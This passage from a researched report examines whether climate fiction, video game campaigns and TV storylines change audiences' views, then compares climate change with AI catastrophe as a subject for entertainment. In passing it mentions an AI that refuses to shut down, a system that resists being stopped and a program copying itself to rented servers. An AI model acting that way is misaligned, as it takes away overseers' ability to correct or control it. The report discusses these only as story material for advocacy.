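| Aged 18 to 34 | 62.1% | 38.5% |
| Liberal or very liberal | 50.1% | 39.5% |
| Conservative or very conservative | 17.1% | 29.5% |
| Concerned about climate change a great deal or a fair amount | 72.3% | 57.4% |

He calls the second group non-readers, but he doesn't appear to have screened out people who had read climate fiction, so the true gaps may be slightly larger. The books could have caused some of the readers' extra concern, but they are unlikely to explain the readers' younger age or much of their more liberal politics. Most climate novels have their subject on the back cover, so people already worried about climate change were probably more likely to choose them.

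Conservatives who did read the books mostly found reasons to discount them. One liked the story of *Flight Behavior* but thought Kingsolver had exaggerated the danger to butterflies because she was a known climate advocate.

When Schneider-Mayerson asked readers how the book they had read made them feel, only 26% of the answers were even slightly positive. Readers of *The Collapse of Western Civilization*, a mock history from the distant future, reported feeling "helpless and angry" or "quite depressed". He argues that feelings such as guilt, sadness and helplessness discourage people from acting, and some of his readers did sound resigned. But he didn't test whether the gloomier readers took less action than the others. One man found *The Healer*, a thriller set in a collapsing Helsinki, bleak and horrible, but he also said it made him want to do something to prevent such a future.

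Almost half the readers (48.4%) had discussed the book with friends or family. This is encouraging because Americans rarely talk about the climate, although people discuss novels on every subject. The actions readers took were often trivial. After reading *Flight Behavior*, a teacher in Texas reconsidered her priorities and switched to recyclable shopping bags. In a second survey, 86 readers of Bacigalupi's *The Water Knife* ranked recycling as the most effective response to climate change, well ahead of voting. People who hadn't been recruited as readers of the book gave similar rankings, so readers don't seem to have learned much from the novel about which responses are effective.

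*The Water Knife*, a violent thriller about a drought in the American Southwest, attracted more conservatives and moderates than other climate fiction did. The book was meant to create sympathy for climate migrants, but it made one reader afraid of them. In Schneider-Mayerson's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, a cashier who called himself very liberal imagined what people without clean water would do to him to get his, and wrote, "That thought frightens me."

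Schneider-Mayerson concludes that fiction will reach more of the unconvinced if it isn't marketed as climate fiction. Some novelists dislike the label for a different reason. According to an essay in Literary Hub, the label makes readers treat every character and plot choice as a message about the climate. The Climate Fiction Prize depends on that label. The prize may bring a novel more readers while putting off the people advocates most want to persuade.

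These recollections come from a small group of paid volunteers, some of whom had read the book years before, so they are better evidence of the range of reactions to climate fiction than of its effects.

### The experiment with two short stories

Schneider-Mayerson and five colleagues, most of them connected with Yale's climate communication programme, published the first experimental test of climate fiction in 2020. They recruited only people in the "Concerned" and "Cautious" groups of the Yale classification, and Grist adds that the participants were interested in reading fiction. Weber (2024), in *Does Climate Fiction (and Filmmaking) Work?*, says the team recruited "more than 2,000" people. The sample is also reported as 1,671, which may be the number left for analysis.

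The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three stories. Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter" is set in a future Southwest that has run short of water. In Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", a businessman and a climate scientist talk about global warming on a plane while another passenger has a heart attack. The comparison group read a David Foster Wallace story unrelated to the environment.

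The two climate stories had similar effects. Compared with the third group, their readers worried more about global warming, thought it more important, and were more likely to believe that it would harm them personally and would cause more droughts, poverty and refugees. Schneider-Mayerson describes the effects as small to medium. Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test* reports that readers' absorption in the story partly explained many of these effects. As with *Don't Look Up*, though, readers who were already worried may have found the stories more absorbing.

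A month later, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Some effect may have remained, but it was probably small. With 1,671 people split evenly into three groups, a standardised effect below about 0.12 would not have counted as significant, and the threshold would have been higher if some people didn't return for the second survey. The effect on Indonesian viewers' opinions faded similarly in the television trial.

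Schneider-Mayerson thinks the result is probably a lower limit on the effect of climate fiction, because people spend many hours with a novel and also encounter climate stories in other media. That is plausible for a good novel but less so for a contest story. Readers in the experiment had agreed to take part and were given work by accomplished authors, while a visitor to a website can give up after a paragraph. The result also applies only to people with views in the middle, because the researchers left out the "Alarmed", who are probably the keenest readers of climate fiction, and the "Doubtful" and "Dismissive", whom advocates would most like to convert.

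Other experiments give more reason for caution about prose:

- The British trial in *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* also had a group that read plain scientific text, adapted from a United Nations climate report. They supported climate policies more than people who read a story about someone taking deliberate environmental action. They also felt sadder and guiltier, which is awkward for the theory that such feelings put people off.
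- In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a randomised test of personalised letters, reading them seemed to increase empathy with future generations. The researchers detected no change in support for climate policy or in donations to charity.
- Małecki and Schneider-Mayerson, in a chapter on research methods, describe an experiment with a passage about the illegal slaughter of horses. It changed attitudes to animal welfare equally whether readers believed it came from a detective novel or from journalism. A campaign might do as well with good reporting.

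### The case for prose

Prose's strongest advantages over film are that it is cheaper and faster to produce. Arizona State announced its contest in February 2020 and published the anthology less than 15 months later. A film begun at the same time might not have had a finished script by then. A short story is also complete once it is written, whereas a winning script, such as one from the Blue Sky contest linked to Hollywood, Health & Society, still needs a producer.

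The main objection to climate fiction is that it reaches people who already agree, and the survey largely supports this. Schneider-Mayerson answers that moving someone from "Concerned" to "Alarmed" is worthwhile, because the Alarmed are much more likely to act. But the extra worry isn't worth much if it fades within a month and leads mainly to small steps like using reusable shopping bags. It would be worth more if the story showed readers something useful to do, and contest organizers can ask for that in the brief.

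A book can also matter by reaching a few influential people. Anna Sewell's *Black Beauty*, an 1877 novel narrated by a horse, inspired British laws against cruelty to horses. Małecki and Schneider-Mayerson mention it but rightly warn that such cases may be anomalies. Advocates can't plan for another *Black Beauty*, but they can make many attempts if the stories are cheap to produce.

Prose fiction seems weak at persuading the public directly, but more promising as a cheap way to find stories that could later reach a much larger audience on screen. Someone has to show those stories to filmmakers first. The judges of the 2026 Climate Fiction Prize were two novelists, a theatre critic, a climate scientist and a broadcaster who reviews books. Adding a film or television producer to the panel would cost little.

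## Climate commitments by video game companies

Short stories are cheap to commission, but it is hard to find readers for them. A popular video game already has an audience, often millions of daily players, and its studio can add new material at any time. Since 2019 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has tried to use these advantages through an alliance of game companies called Playing for the Planet. The alliance has placed environmental messages in games with enormous audiences, but there is little evidence that these messages change what players do. A game that researchers helped to design did better in a randomised trial.

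### The pledges of 2019

The Playing for the Planet Alliance launched in September 2019 at UN headquarters in New York. Its founders included Sony, Microsoft, Google Stadia, Ubisoft, Supercell and Rovio, the maker of *Angry Birds*. UNEP announced that 21 companies would together cut carbon dioxide emissions by 30 million tonnes by 2030, plant millions of trees and put "green nudges" into their games. GRID-Arendal's *Playing For The Planet Alliance Launch Video* puts the founders' combined audience at 970 million players.

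Some of these promises concerned the companies' own pollution. Supercell said it would offset the whole footprint of its community, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Game companies look to spark climate change debate*, and Sony pointed to its work on making consoles use less power. Other promises concerned what players would see. A message in a game, like a line in a television script, can cut emissions only by influencing its audience, whereas a more efficient console cuts them even if its owner never thinks about the climate.

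Emissions promises should therefore be easier to check, but so far outsiders can't check them well. The latest annual report, Playing for the Planet's *A Year in Review*, covers 2025 and gives no running total towards the 30 million tonnes. It reports that 70% of members calculate their indirect emissions, those from suppliers, travel and customers. But most leave out the electricity people use to play their games, which is typically the largest source. Only 46.1% have a net zero target, the same share as in 2024. Judging by the percentages, about 30 companies answered a question about plans for cutting emissions: five had published a validated plan, eight were writing one and 17 had neither. Members have also decided for themselves whether they are on track, though the alliance planned to start assessing them independently in 2026.

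### How the Green Game Jam works

In the alliance's Green Game Jam, studios add environmental material to games that are already running, whereas participants in a game jam normally build small new games in a few days. These additions, which the alliance calls "green activations", can be new maps, storylines, timed events or messages. According to UNEP, eleven companies committed to making them for the first jam, in spring 2020. In 2025, 47 games took part, and Playing for the Planet's *57 Green Game Jam 2026 Participants Announced* shows that the event is still growing.

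A typical example is the 2025 entry from the German company GameDuell, a campaign about rainforests and endangered species in two card games, *Rummy Fun* and *Skat Treff*. Players read about the damage, answered trivia questions and could buy in-game items in support of conservation. Daily engagement was 25.9% higher in *Rummy Fun* and 22.6% higher in *Skat Treff* than during earlier events. Players sent in 11,775 statements of support for the environment. Afterwards GameDuell donated €12,500 to protect 80,000 square metres of rainforest, about 11 football pitches.

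*June's Journey*, a game by the studio Wooga, ran four events set in East Africa that introduced players to local plants and animals. The campaign led to the planting of 25,000 trees and the protection of about seven hectares of wildlife habitat. It also brought in 25% more revenue than Wooga had forecast.

### Players reached and players changed

The alliance reports that 235 million daily active users "engaged" with environmental themes in 2025. A daily active user is someone who opens the game on a given day, so the figure may include people who skipped the event and may count someone who plays two of the games twice. The total was 108 million across 45 activations in 2024, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Green Game Jam reached 108m daily active players to spur real-world climate* (2025). The total more than doubled while the number of activations barely rose, so the growth probably reflects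 the size of the games that entered.

UNEP has gone further in treating audience size as an outcome. Looking back on the first jam, it wrote that more than 110 million players "were also supporting green initiatives" such as tree planting, though presumably nearly all of them had only played a game that included such an initiative.

Counts of player actions are much smaller. The 2025 jam asked players to say online why nature matters to them, and 71,000 did, or three for every 10,000 daily users. If GameDuell's statements are part of this total, two card games supplied a sixth of it, so audience size is a poor guide to how many people will respond. It is also a poor guide to how much money a jam will raise. The 2023 jam raised over $700,000 from games with 85 million daily users, or about $8 per thousand users. The 2025 jam had nearly three times as many daily users but raised $284,486, or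 about $1.20 per thousand. Fundraising was not the main aim in 2025, which may explain much of the drop.

Surveys of players give more favorable results. The UN Development Programme's *In-game poll reveals gamers adopt greener habits after playing games* reports that, in the Play2Act poll, 79% of respondents who had played games with green content said they had since made at least one greener change, such as using less energy. More than 181,000 people took part, according to PocketGamer.biz's *PlanetPlay reports 79% of players made eco-friendly changes*. As with surveys of filmgoers, self-selection could explain much of this result, even with such a large sample.

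A better study, Rodger, Whittle and York's *Game On*, looked at *Love & Pies*, a puzzle game about a single mother restoring her family's café. For 21 days in 2024, players could complete milestones that unlocked stories from climate activists and helped to build a shared garden. The researchers surveyed players before and after the event and linked the answers to records of each person's activity in the game. Players who completed more milestones felt slightly better informed afterwards, and slightly more confident that they could, for instance, eat more vegetarian meals. The researchers found no clear evidence that behaviour had changed, even by the players' own account.

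Even the small gains are uncertain. *Evaluating the Effect of a Commercial Video Game on Pro-Environmental Behaviour* covered 33,910 participants but, according to its abstract, had no comparison group that missed the event. Some players may have finished more milestones and learned more because they were already interested in the subject.

The alliance paid for this research and then overstated its findings. Playing for the Planet (2025) told studios that players who completed about 20 milestones showed "meaningful shifts in the climate behaviours" the game promoted. The researchers had found shifts in what players said they knew and felt able to do. Studios that rely on the alliance's summary will expect a change in behaviour that nobody has observed.

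### Advice for game designers

Game designers got a climate guide in April 2022, the same month as Good Energy's playbook for screenwriters. Volunteers in the International Game Developers Association (IGDA), a professional body, produced it with researchers and activists. The 84-page *Environmental Game Design Playbook* (Whittle, York et al., 2022) describes four predictors of environmentally friendly behaviour and 19 design tactics. Each tactic comes with an imaginary example, a real game that uses it, and some warnings.

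Alenda Chang, a games scholar who co-wrote the guide, describes several of the tactics in *Ecogames* (2024), a collection edited by op de Beke, Raessens and Werning. One is the "no-win scenario". The guide's example is a game about running an oil company, in which the oil eventually runs out and the company goes bankrupt however well the player manages it. Designers are normally taught to let a good player win, so the guide advises using such a defeat to explain something, never as a punishment. Another tactic is "conflicting goals", in which the player might be a mayor who has to clean up the town's electricity supply and improve its transport at the same time.

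Good Energy's questions for writers start from the story, while the designers' guide starts from the change the designer wants to see in the player and then offers ways to bring it about. One Billion Resilient's *Environmental Game Design Playbook*, an online introduction to the guide, stresses that it is "not a strict formula", but it still states the aim of changing people much more openly than most advice to screenwriters does.

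The requests also differ in how much work they take. Adding solar panels to a roof is as easy for a game artist as for a screenwriter, but changing a rule is much harder. If fuel in a strategy game becomes finite, the studio has to rebalance and retest everything players build with that fuel. This may be why studios in the jam so often add a quiz or a themed event rather than change the rules.

Absorption may be a drawback in a game, although it is thought to make films and novels more persuasive. Playing for the Planet warns studios that fully absorbed players find it hard to take in new knowledge, and suggests interrupting the action at a suitable moment. Absorption could still help stories, since a story can carry its message in the plot, whereas a fact about recycling in a puzzle game distracts from the puzzle.

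### What a rule can teach

The guide's example of a successful no-win game is *September 12th*, a short online game from 2003 about the response to terrorism. The player can strike at terrorists in a town, but each strike leaves grieving bystanders who become terrorists. If a film character stated this idea in one line, a sceptical viewer could quickly dismiss it, whereas a player can try striking more often or more carefully and will keep seeing the consequences.

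Climate change suits games because much of it concerns delayed harms and awkward trade-offs, which are hard to put into dialogue. Steinhauser and Vollgruber's *Climate Survivors* cites *Civilization VI: Gathering Storm* as a strategy game in which players' own actions affect the climate and then harm them. A game about advanced AI could similarly let players discover how hard a powerful system is to switch off.

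But a game's rules only express its designer's opinions. *September 12th* can't show that military strikes create terrorists, because its designer wrote that outcome into the rules. An oil company could commission an equally absorbing game in which oil never runs out. Players may find a rule more convincing than a speech because they feel they discovered it themselves, so it matters more that the rule is accurate.

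### The trial of *Pecking Orders*

The best evidence on whether a climate game changes behaviour comes from *Pecking Orders*, a 45-minute browser game that researchers at Oxford developed with Sony and the studio Media Molecule. Its main story isn't about the environment, but the player has to choose food along the way. Fang, Innocenti and Vogt (2025) registered the design in *Can combining education and entertainment in video games promote pro-environmental behaviour?* before the trial began. They planned four versions of the game and assigned players to them at random.

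| Version | What follows each food choice | How the game ends |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | The same way whatever the player chose |
| Nature | The landscape thrives or shows damage | A flourishing or a degraded environment |
| Social | Other characters comment on the choice | A sustainable-living club invites the player to join, or asks them to reconsider their past actions |
| Both | The two kinds of feedback alternate | A mixture of the two |

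After playing, people did a weekly shop on a £50 budget in an imitation online supermarket that listed about 300 real Tesco products. The researchers scored each basket for its environmental impact.

The trial involved 4,034 British adults. *Fun and change* (Fang, Innocenti and Vogt, 2026) reports that those who played one of the three environmental versions chose baskets with 20% less impact than the control group's. Two to three weeks later, the difference was still 8–10%. The difference lasted especially well among people whose habits were least sustainable at the start. That is unusual and encouraging, because climate novels mostly seem to reach readers who are already worried.

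The shopping task is more demanding than a question about intentions, but it isn't the same as buying food. Ten participants, chosen at random, would get their baskets free, so each person's chance of winning was worth about 12 pence. Someone who has just finished a game about sustainable food may choose lentils in the task and still buy mince at the shop. The film about meat changed people's intentions but not what they ate, which is a reason for caution here. Sony also paid for the research, according to Smith School (2025), and received an award for the game from Playing for the Planet, which Sony had helped to found.

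The trial also doesn't show whether games teach better than other media. The three environmental versions gave players scientific information about food that the control version left out, so the facts alone, rather than the thriving landscape or the talkative characters, might have produced the effect. Comparing players with people who read the same facts, and with people who watched a recording of someone else playing, would show how much the player's own choices mattered.

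It is also unclear whether the result would carry over to a commercial game. Participants had agreed to play for most of an hour, and sustainable food took up 15–20% of the text. A *Love & Pies* player could ignore the climate stories and just play the puzzles. Anyone can now play *Pecking Orders* for free, but they have to seek it out.

### Whether the pledges are publicity

Environmental events can be good for business. The alliance advertises the extra revenue from *June's Journey* and reports that a nature campaign in the Chinese game *Honor of Kings* created 69% more social media buzz than the game's other big collaborations. Op de Beke and colleagues give an older example from *Pokémon GO*, whose developer promised to plant a tree for every player who walked five kilometres on a particular day. The promise also gave people who had stopped playing a reason to come back.

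Profit alone doesn't make a campaign dishonest. Wooga's trees are real even if the company made money from them, and a studio is more likely to repeat an event that pays for itself. The danger is that studios will choose subjects to please players. The jam's theme was nature in 2025 and "Reefs and Rainforests" in 2026. Both offer attractive animals and scenery, and neither raises awkward questions about the electricity that games consume. Eggel and Fizek point out in *Game Makers against the Climate Apocalypse* that even games with green themes add to environmental damage through their supply chains and hardware.

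Chang is also suspicious of the corporate pledges, and notes that Microsoft and Apple have promoted their climate records while supporting lobbyists who oppose environmental reform. Another scholar she discusses, Benjamin Abraham, thinks it is a mistake to expect games to convert people who deny climate change, and would rather see the industry switch to renewable energy. Chang hasn't given up on players or designers, but so far the evidence on brief events favors Abraham. When the Ubisoft studio Massive Entertainment slowed the pause menu in *Star Wars Outlaws* to one frame per second, the menu's power draw fell to about a fifth of the available power. The change saves electricity whenever someone leaves the game paused, without requiring the player to learn anything.

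## Nuclear and AI storylines promoted through USC's Hollywood, Health & Society

AI risk advocates have already tried some of the climate advocates' methods through Hollywood, Health & Society, the expert-advice programme at the USC centre that counted climate words in scripts. The programme began promoting stories about nuclear weapons in 2015 and took up AI a few years later. Some viewers seem to have learned a fact or two from its main nuclear storyline without changing their opinions. Its AI work has dealt with autonomous weapons and hopeful futures, not loss of control, and nobody seems to have measured its effect on viewers.

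Nuclear war resembles AI catastrophe more than climate change does. Viewers already live with heat waves and floods, but a full-scale nuclear war has never happened, so a drama has to make people care about something they can only imagine. In addition, a few officials make the important decisions, and ordinary viewers can do little except press for policy changes.

### A false alarm in *Madam Secretary*

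The programme's best-documented nuclear storyline is "Night Watch", the fourth-season finale of *Madam Secretary*, a political drama that also covered climate change. CBS broadcast it on 20 May 2018. The president is playing golf when he is told that Russia has launched a nuclear attack. He orders a counterattack, but the warning is false. A problem in the chain of command delays the launch just long enough for his staff to stop it with seconds to spare. The president declassifies the incident, the public demands safer rules, and the government adopts them within a few years. *Nightwatch* (Kim, 2020), a dissertation on the episode, traces the plot to a real false alarm in the 1970s, when someone mistook a simulation for a Russian attack.

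Kate Folb, the programme's director, helped introduce the showrunners to Joe Cirincione, who ran the anti-nuclear foundation Ploughshares Fund. He and other experts explained what would happen if the White House believed missiles were on their way. In NTI's *Did You Catch the Madam Secretary Season Finale?*, the co-writer David Grae says the team also consulted Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, as well as experts on both sides of the issue.

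The dialogue seems to reflect these briefings. After the false alarm, the secretary of state, Elizabeth McCord, explains that military commanders have three minutes to raise the alarm, a coordinator has two minutes to call the president, and the president has five minutes to decide. The writers could have found these numbers themselves, but a timetable like this is the kind of detail a nuclear expert would supply. Ploughshares Fund suggests that the episode might not have happened without Folb's introductions. That claim is harder to accept, because the fund's president was one of the advisers and Folb herself said that the process "starts with writers".

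The programme stayed involved with the episode after the script was finished. According to Hollywood, Health & Society's *Madam Secretary, Nuclear Threats and International Security*, the programme arranged for experts to post on Twitter during the broadcast, and the show's hashtag was in the site's top ten for two hours. An online question session with Moniz and Grae the next day had 6,000 viewers. Later that year the programme gave the episode one of its awards. It also surveyed viewers, which means it evaluated an episode it had helped with and promoted.

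### What regular viewers learned

Kim analysed the programme's survey for her doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the days before the finale, 740 regular viewers answered questions about nuclear weapons. Of these, 295 answered again within nine days of the broadcast; 180 had watched the episode and 115 had not. All of them had said beforehand that they would probably watch it within a month, and those who reported watching had to answer questions about it correctly.

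Two questions tested whether people knew what "hair-trigger alert" means (keeping nuclear weapons ready to launch) and whether anyone can turn a missile back after launch. People who had seen the episode improved by 0.16 correct answers more than people who hadn't, or about one extra correct answer for every six viewers. Kim calls this difference significant, although its p-value of 0.053 is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Neither question showed a significant difference when she analyzed it separately.

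Kim found no significant change in attitudes to nuclear policy or in how likely people were to take political action. Viewers were also no more confident that the risk of a nuclear attack or accident could be reduced. Kim had some reason to expect a better result, because "Night Watch" shows the public successfully demanding a change in policy. She thought earlier research on films such as *The Day After* had found mixed effects partly because those films showed destruction and offered no way to prevent it.

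However, the study was too small to rule out a modest effect on opinions. The experiments that Rahmani and colleagues pooled had an average effect on attitudes of 0.28, and comparing 180 people with 115 would detect an effect of that size only about two times in three. The results are therefore weak evidence that the episode changed no opinions, though they fit the Indonesian climate trial, in which viewers learned facts much more readily than they changed their views.

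Kim's most interesting result is that the episode seemed to teach more liberal viewers a good deal and more conservative viewers nothing. She used a statistical method to sort people into two groups by their answers on ideology, foreign policy and nuclear weapons. One group, with 112 people, was more liberal, less keen on military force and more opposed to nuclear weapons. The other, with 171, was more conservative and hawkish. The table shows how much each group's knowledge improved relative to liberals who hadn't watched.

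| Extra correct answers out of two | Did not watch | Watched |
|---|---|---|
| More liberal and dovish | 0 | 0.43 |
| More conservative and hawkish | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Kim suggests that viewers take in the parts of a story that suit their beliefs and dismiss the rest. That may be true, but the table can also be read another way. Conservatives who missed the episode improved about as much as those who saw it. Nobody knows why, but probably only about 70 conservatives missed it, so chance could easily have raised their scores. If they had improved no more than the liberals who missed it, the episode would seem to have taught conservatives about half as much as it taught liberals.

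Conservative viewers also reported more positive emotions after the episode, and viewers with more positive emotions learned less. Kim suggests that conservatives may have concluded that the system worked, since somebody stopped the launch. Or their answers may have reflected their feelings about the final scene, in which McCord tells her husband that she has decided to run for president. The first explanation should concern anyone planning a drama in which people switch off a dangerous AI just in time, because a near miss can reassure viewers as well as frighten them.

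How absorbed viewers were in the story didn't explain the difference between the two groups. Nor did how realistic they found it.

The study's main weakness is that participants chose for themselves whether to watch the finale before the second survey. Those who did were about three years older on average and less educated than those who didn't, and may have been keener fans. Kim adjusted for age and education, but not for enthusiasm. The comparison is still much better than one between fans and the general public, because all the participants followed the show and meant to see the finale.

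The first survey may have affected the results too. A person who has just failed to define "hair-trigger alert" is likely to pay attention when a character explains it a few days later. Ordinary viewers had no such prompt, so they may have learned less. Surveying also ended nine days after the broadcast, too early to show whether anyone remembered the answers for long.

### Who posted about the episode

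Kim also collected 3,629 tweets that used the show's hashtag in the week after the broadcast. Most were retweets. Among the 699 original posts she classified, the most common theme was enjoyment of the show (202 posts), and only 12 showed someone learning about nuclear weapons. Many viewers were more excited that McCord was going to run for president. Advocates who help with one storyline can't stop the writers from putting a more exciting one next to it.

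Experts and organisations held 44 of the 348 accounts but wrote 28% of the posts, including 40 of the 60 that took a position on nuclear policy. The programme had arranged for some of them to take part, so its own campaign produced part of the online response. Their posts may still have been useful, because they linked viewers to lists of false alarms that had really happened and explained points that the drama had passed over quickly, much as a companion video would.

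The most retweeted post came from Senator Ed Markey, who used the episode to promote his bill requiring the president to get approval from Congress before starting a nuclear war. It had 948 retweets and 2,134 likes, slightly fewer likes than a joke by the show's star, Téa Leoni. The bill didn't pass in that Congress, and it probably wouldn't have prevented the crisis in "Night Watch", because the president there believes he is retaliating. But the episode gave a politician an occasion to talk about nuclear policy to people who had tuned in for a drama. Advocates could plan for that by having a bill ready that matches the plot.

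### The episode about killer robots

*Madam Secretary* turned to AI the following year with an episode about fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. According to Human Rights Watch's *‘Killer Robots’ Debate Hits the Small Screen* (2019), two of the group's staff visited the writers by invitation in June 2019, and the episode aired on 20 October. McCord, who is now president, considers using the weapons to capture the man behind an attack on the United Nations. She sends a team of Navy SEALs instead, then persuades China and Russia to join the United States in a ban on the weapons.

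The episode closely matched the campaigners' position. McCord secures a treaty, which is what Human Rights Watch wanted, and tells the nation that "meaningful human control" safeguards our survival in warfare. Campaigners against these weapons use the same phrase. In reality, the United States and Russia had helped to block treaty negotiations that August, and China supported a ban on using the weapons but not on developing them. Hollywood, Health & Society lists Human Rights Watch among the experts who briefed the show's writers, and it gave the episode an award in 2020.

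The episode is closer to a story about the misuse of AI than one about loss of control. Its weapons are tiny drones that use facial recognition to hunt people, and a government or terrorist group with enough of them could kill a great many. But "human control" is used more narrowly here than in most discussions of AI catastrophe. For campaigners against autonomous weapons, it means that a person decides whether to attack. People who fear losing control of AI ask whether anyone could stop a system that is smarter than humans and resists being stopped. A viewer could agree with all of McCord's speech without considering that problem.

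There seems to be no public study of how this episode affected its viewers. A randomised trial would be cheap because the episode already exists. Including a question about AI systems in general would show whether worry about armed drones carries over to other dangers from AI.

### The grant and the panel

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, especially AI, partly funded the AI work. Future of Life Institute's *University of Southern California* (2023) describes a $170,000 grant to the programme. The grant was meant to support education about the risks of nuclear weapons and about irresponsible uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, and to encourage positive visions of a future with responsible AI development. The description doesn't mention AI that escapes human control.

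In June 2022 the programme held a panel for television writers in Los Angeles. Writers Guild of America East's *From Slaughterbots to Utopias* advertised a discussion of "the risks and benefits" of AI-driven technologies. Two of the four panellists worked for the Future of Life Institute. The others were Keith Eisner, who had accepted the award for the killer robots episode, and Naren Shankar, an executive producer of the space drama *The Expanse*.

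Hollywood, Health & Society's *Slaughterbots to Utopias* concentrates on weapons that already existed or that companies had proposed. It mentions drones in Ukraine that can hunt a target for hours, and a plan by the maker of the Taser to put armed drones in schools. Nine of the 12 members of the company's ethics board resigned over the plan. These are good subjects for television because writers can research them and audiences can picture them. They also let the programme present AI as news rather than science fiction. But with this focus, writers who left the event thinking about the dangers of AI probably had drones in mind.

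Another event, according to Hollywood, Health & Society's *Events*, was a lunchtime webcast about how AI will change ageing, from predicting illness to enriching daily life with virtual reality. One speaker was Emilia Javorsky, who led the Future of Life Institute's work on autonomous weapons and had also been on the museum panel.

### The Blue Sky contest

The programme's most ambitious AI project was the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest of 2022. Its partners included the Future of Life Institute and the Writers Guild of America East, a screenwriters' union. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation helped fund it. Entry was free, and writers had to submit a pilot script for a 30- or 60-minute television comedy or drama, set between 2045 and 2100 in a future where people would want to live. They also had to send a one-sentence summary of the premise and an outline of how the story would develop over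 several episodes.

Every script had to address racial equity, climate change, progress towards peace and the beneficial use of AI. That is a lot to fit into one episode, particularly one that also has to introduce its characters and give viewers a reason to come back. A script could fail for leaving out peace or climate even if it handled AI very well.

Nearly 100 writers entered the contest. Experienced television writers and producers judged the scripts first, then passed the best to experts on the four themes (Hollywood, Health & Society, 2022). Five finalists each received $7,500, a mentor and expert advice on revising their scripts. Their scripts included a political thriller, a young adult drama and a half-hour comedy-drama, so the brief left room for different kinds of story.

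In April 2023 the $20,000 grand prize went to Oriana Schwindt for *Merryville*, about a murder in a small Pennsylvania town that has been a model of peace and prosperity for 50 years. The murder gives the story the conflict that utopias usually lack. Schwindt, who called herself an "inveterate doomer", told Hollywood, Health & Society (2023) that she had enjoyed solving society's problems and then inventing new ones. Her mentor was Neal Baer, a veteran producer of *ER*.

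There appears to be no announcement that anyone has produced or optioned *Merryville*. The contest had never promised either. Under USC's *Terms and Conditions*, writers kept the rights to their work, and only the judges could read the scripts. The timing was also bad, because Hollywood's writers went on strike about three weeks after Schwindt won. A studio may have shown interest privately, since some deals never become public, but there is no sign that the series has reached viewers.

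The contest therefore risked more money per entry than the climate fiction contests did. Its prizes came to $57,500, or about $600 for each script entered, compared with about $3 per story at Arizona State University. The privacy rule also kept other writers from learning from the finalists' work. Publishing the five scripts, with the writers' permission, would have given them at least a few readers.

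The brief required beneficial AI, so the contest didn't test whether writers want to tell stories about AI catastrophe or could tell them well. Entrants did have to explain how their society came about, which left some room for danger. One could have written about a world that had narrowly avoided losing control of its machines. But Baer described *Merryville* as a story about "the potential of technology for doing good". If it reached the screen, it could plausibly leave viewers less worried about AI.

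The Future of Life Institute may have been happy with that. A story about AI used well can show what people stand to lose, and the institute had paid for positive visions as well as warnings. Grist's climate contest reflects a similar belief in hopeful stories. But climate advocates can assume that most of their audience has already heard about the danger, while a hopeful AI drama might be the first serious story about AI that some viewers see.

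### AI work since 2023

The programme doesn't seem to have done much public work on AI since then. Hollywood, Health & Society (2024) still listed AI among the subjects of its recent panels, alongside abortion, systemic racism and end-of-life care. Its announcement *TV Shows That Make a Difference Win New Norman Lear Awards* (2025) highlighted cancer, racism and climate. In 2026, the recent events on its *Events* page covered HIV, caregiving, sleep disorders and abortion, but not AI.

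No public panel or award appears to have dealt with loss of control. Private consultations may have, for example if a writer asked about an AI that refuses to shut down, but the programme doesn't publish a full list of the questions it answers.

A lack of funding is the most likely reason for the gap, since the programme depends on grants and no later grant for its AI work seems to be public. A network of organisations supported its nuclear work, which also drew on years of contact with one receptive show. Its AI work had few known backers, and the Future of Life Institute's grant was for work on weapons and better futures.

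## How AI catastrophe differs from climate change as a subject for entertainment

Climate advocates wanted to get a missing subject onto the screen. AI risk advocates have nearly the opposite problem, because films have shown machines turning on people for decades. This difference affects the choice of tactics most, followed by the short time that may be left and then the lack of anything obvious for viewers to do. The lack of lived experience, the writers' own dispute with AI and the technology industry's money matter less than those three. Disagreement among experts matters less still, and the political parties matter least.

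### Dangerous AI is already on screen

When USC first counted, fewer than 3% of scripts contained a climate word, so even a passing mention was an advance. By contrast, viewers are already familiar with the idea of dangerous AI. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls that when the institute first talked about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. People still bring up the film unprompted. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) quote Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who described it as the one where "the robots came back and killed everybody" and said that people relate to it.

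Most AIs on screen are killer robots, cold computers such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, or companions someone falls in love with, as in *Her*. Part of the reason is practical. John Thickstun, a computer scientist who tried writing a scene with a filmmaker at a workshop, says in Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Ethics of AI through Narrative* (2025) that intelligence is hard to portray because it's "not a visual construction". A robot is easier to film than a program copying itself to rented servers.

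The main request climate advocates make of screenwriters therefore doesn't carry over to AI. A line about the climate establishes that climate change exists in the characters' world, but a line about dangerous AI may only remind viewers of a robot with a gun. AI words are presumably common in scripts already, and an increase in their number wouldn't indicate progress.

The public is also already aware of AI risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Viewers know the robot uprising well, but the familiar stories mostly rush through how people might gradually lose control of a system they had chosen to rely on. A new drama could show that process.

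AI differs less from climate change here than it first seems to, because climate advocates have also had to compete with a familiar film image. Theirs came from *The Day After Tomorrow*, which was still the title people named most 17 years later. Familiarity also helps writers, who don't have to explain the idea of a dangerous AI when pitching it to a studio. But replacing a familiar image with a more accurate one probably takes a whole storyline, while climate advocates can often settle for a single line.

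### A series may arrive too late

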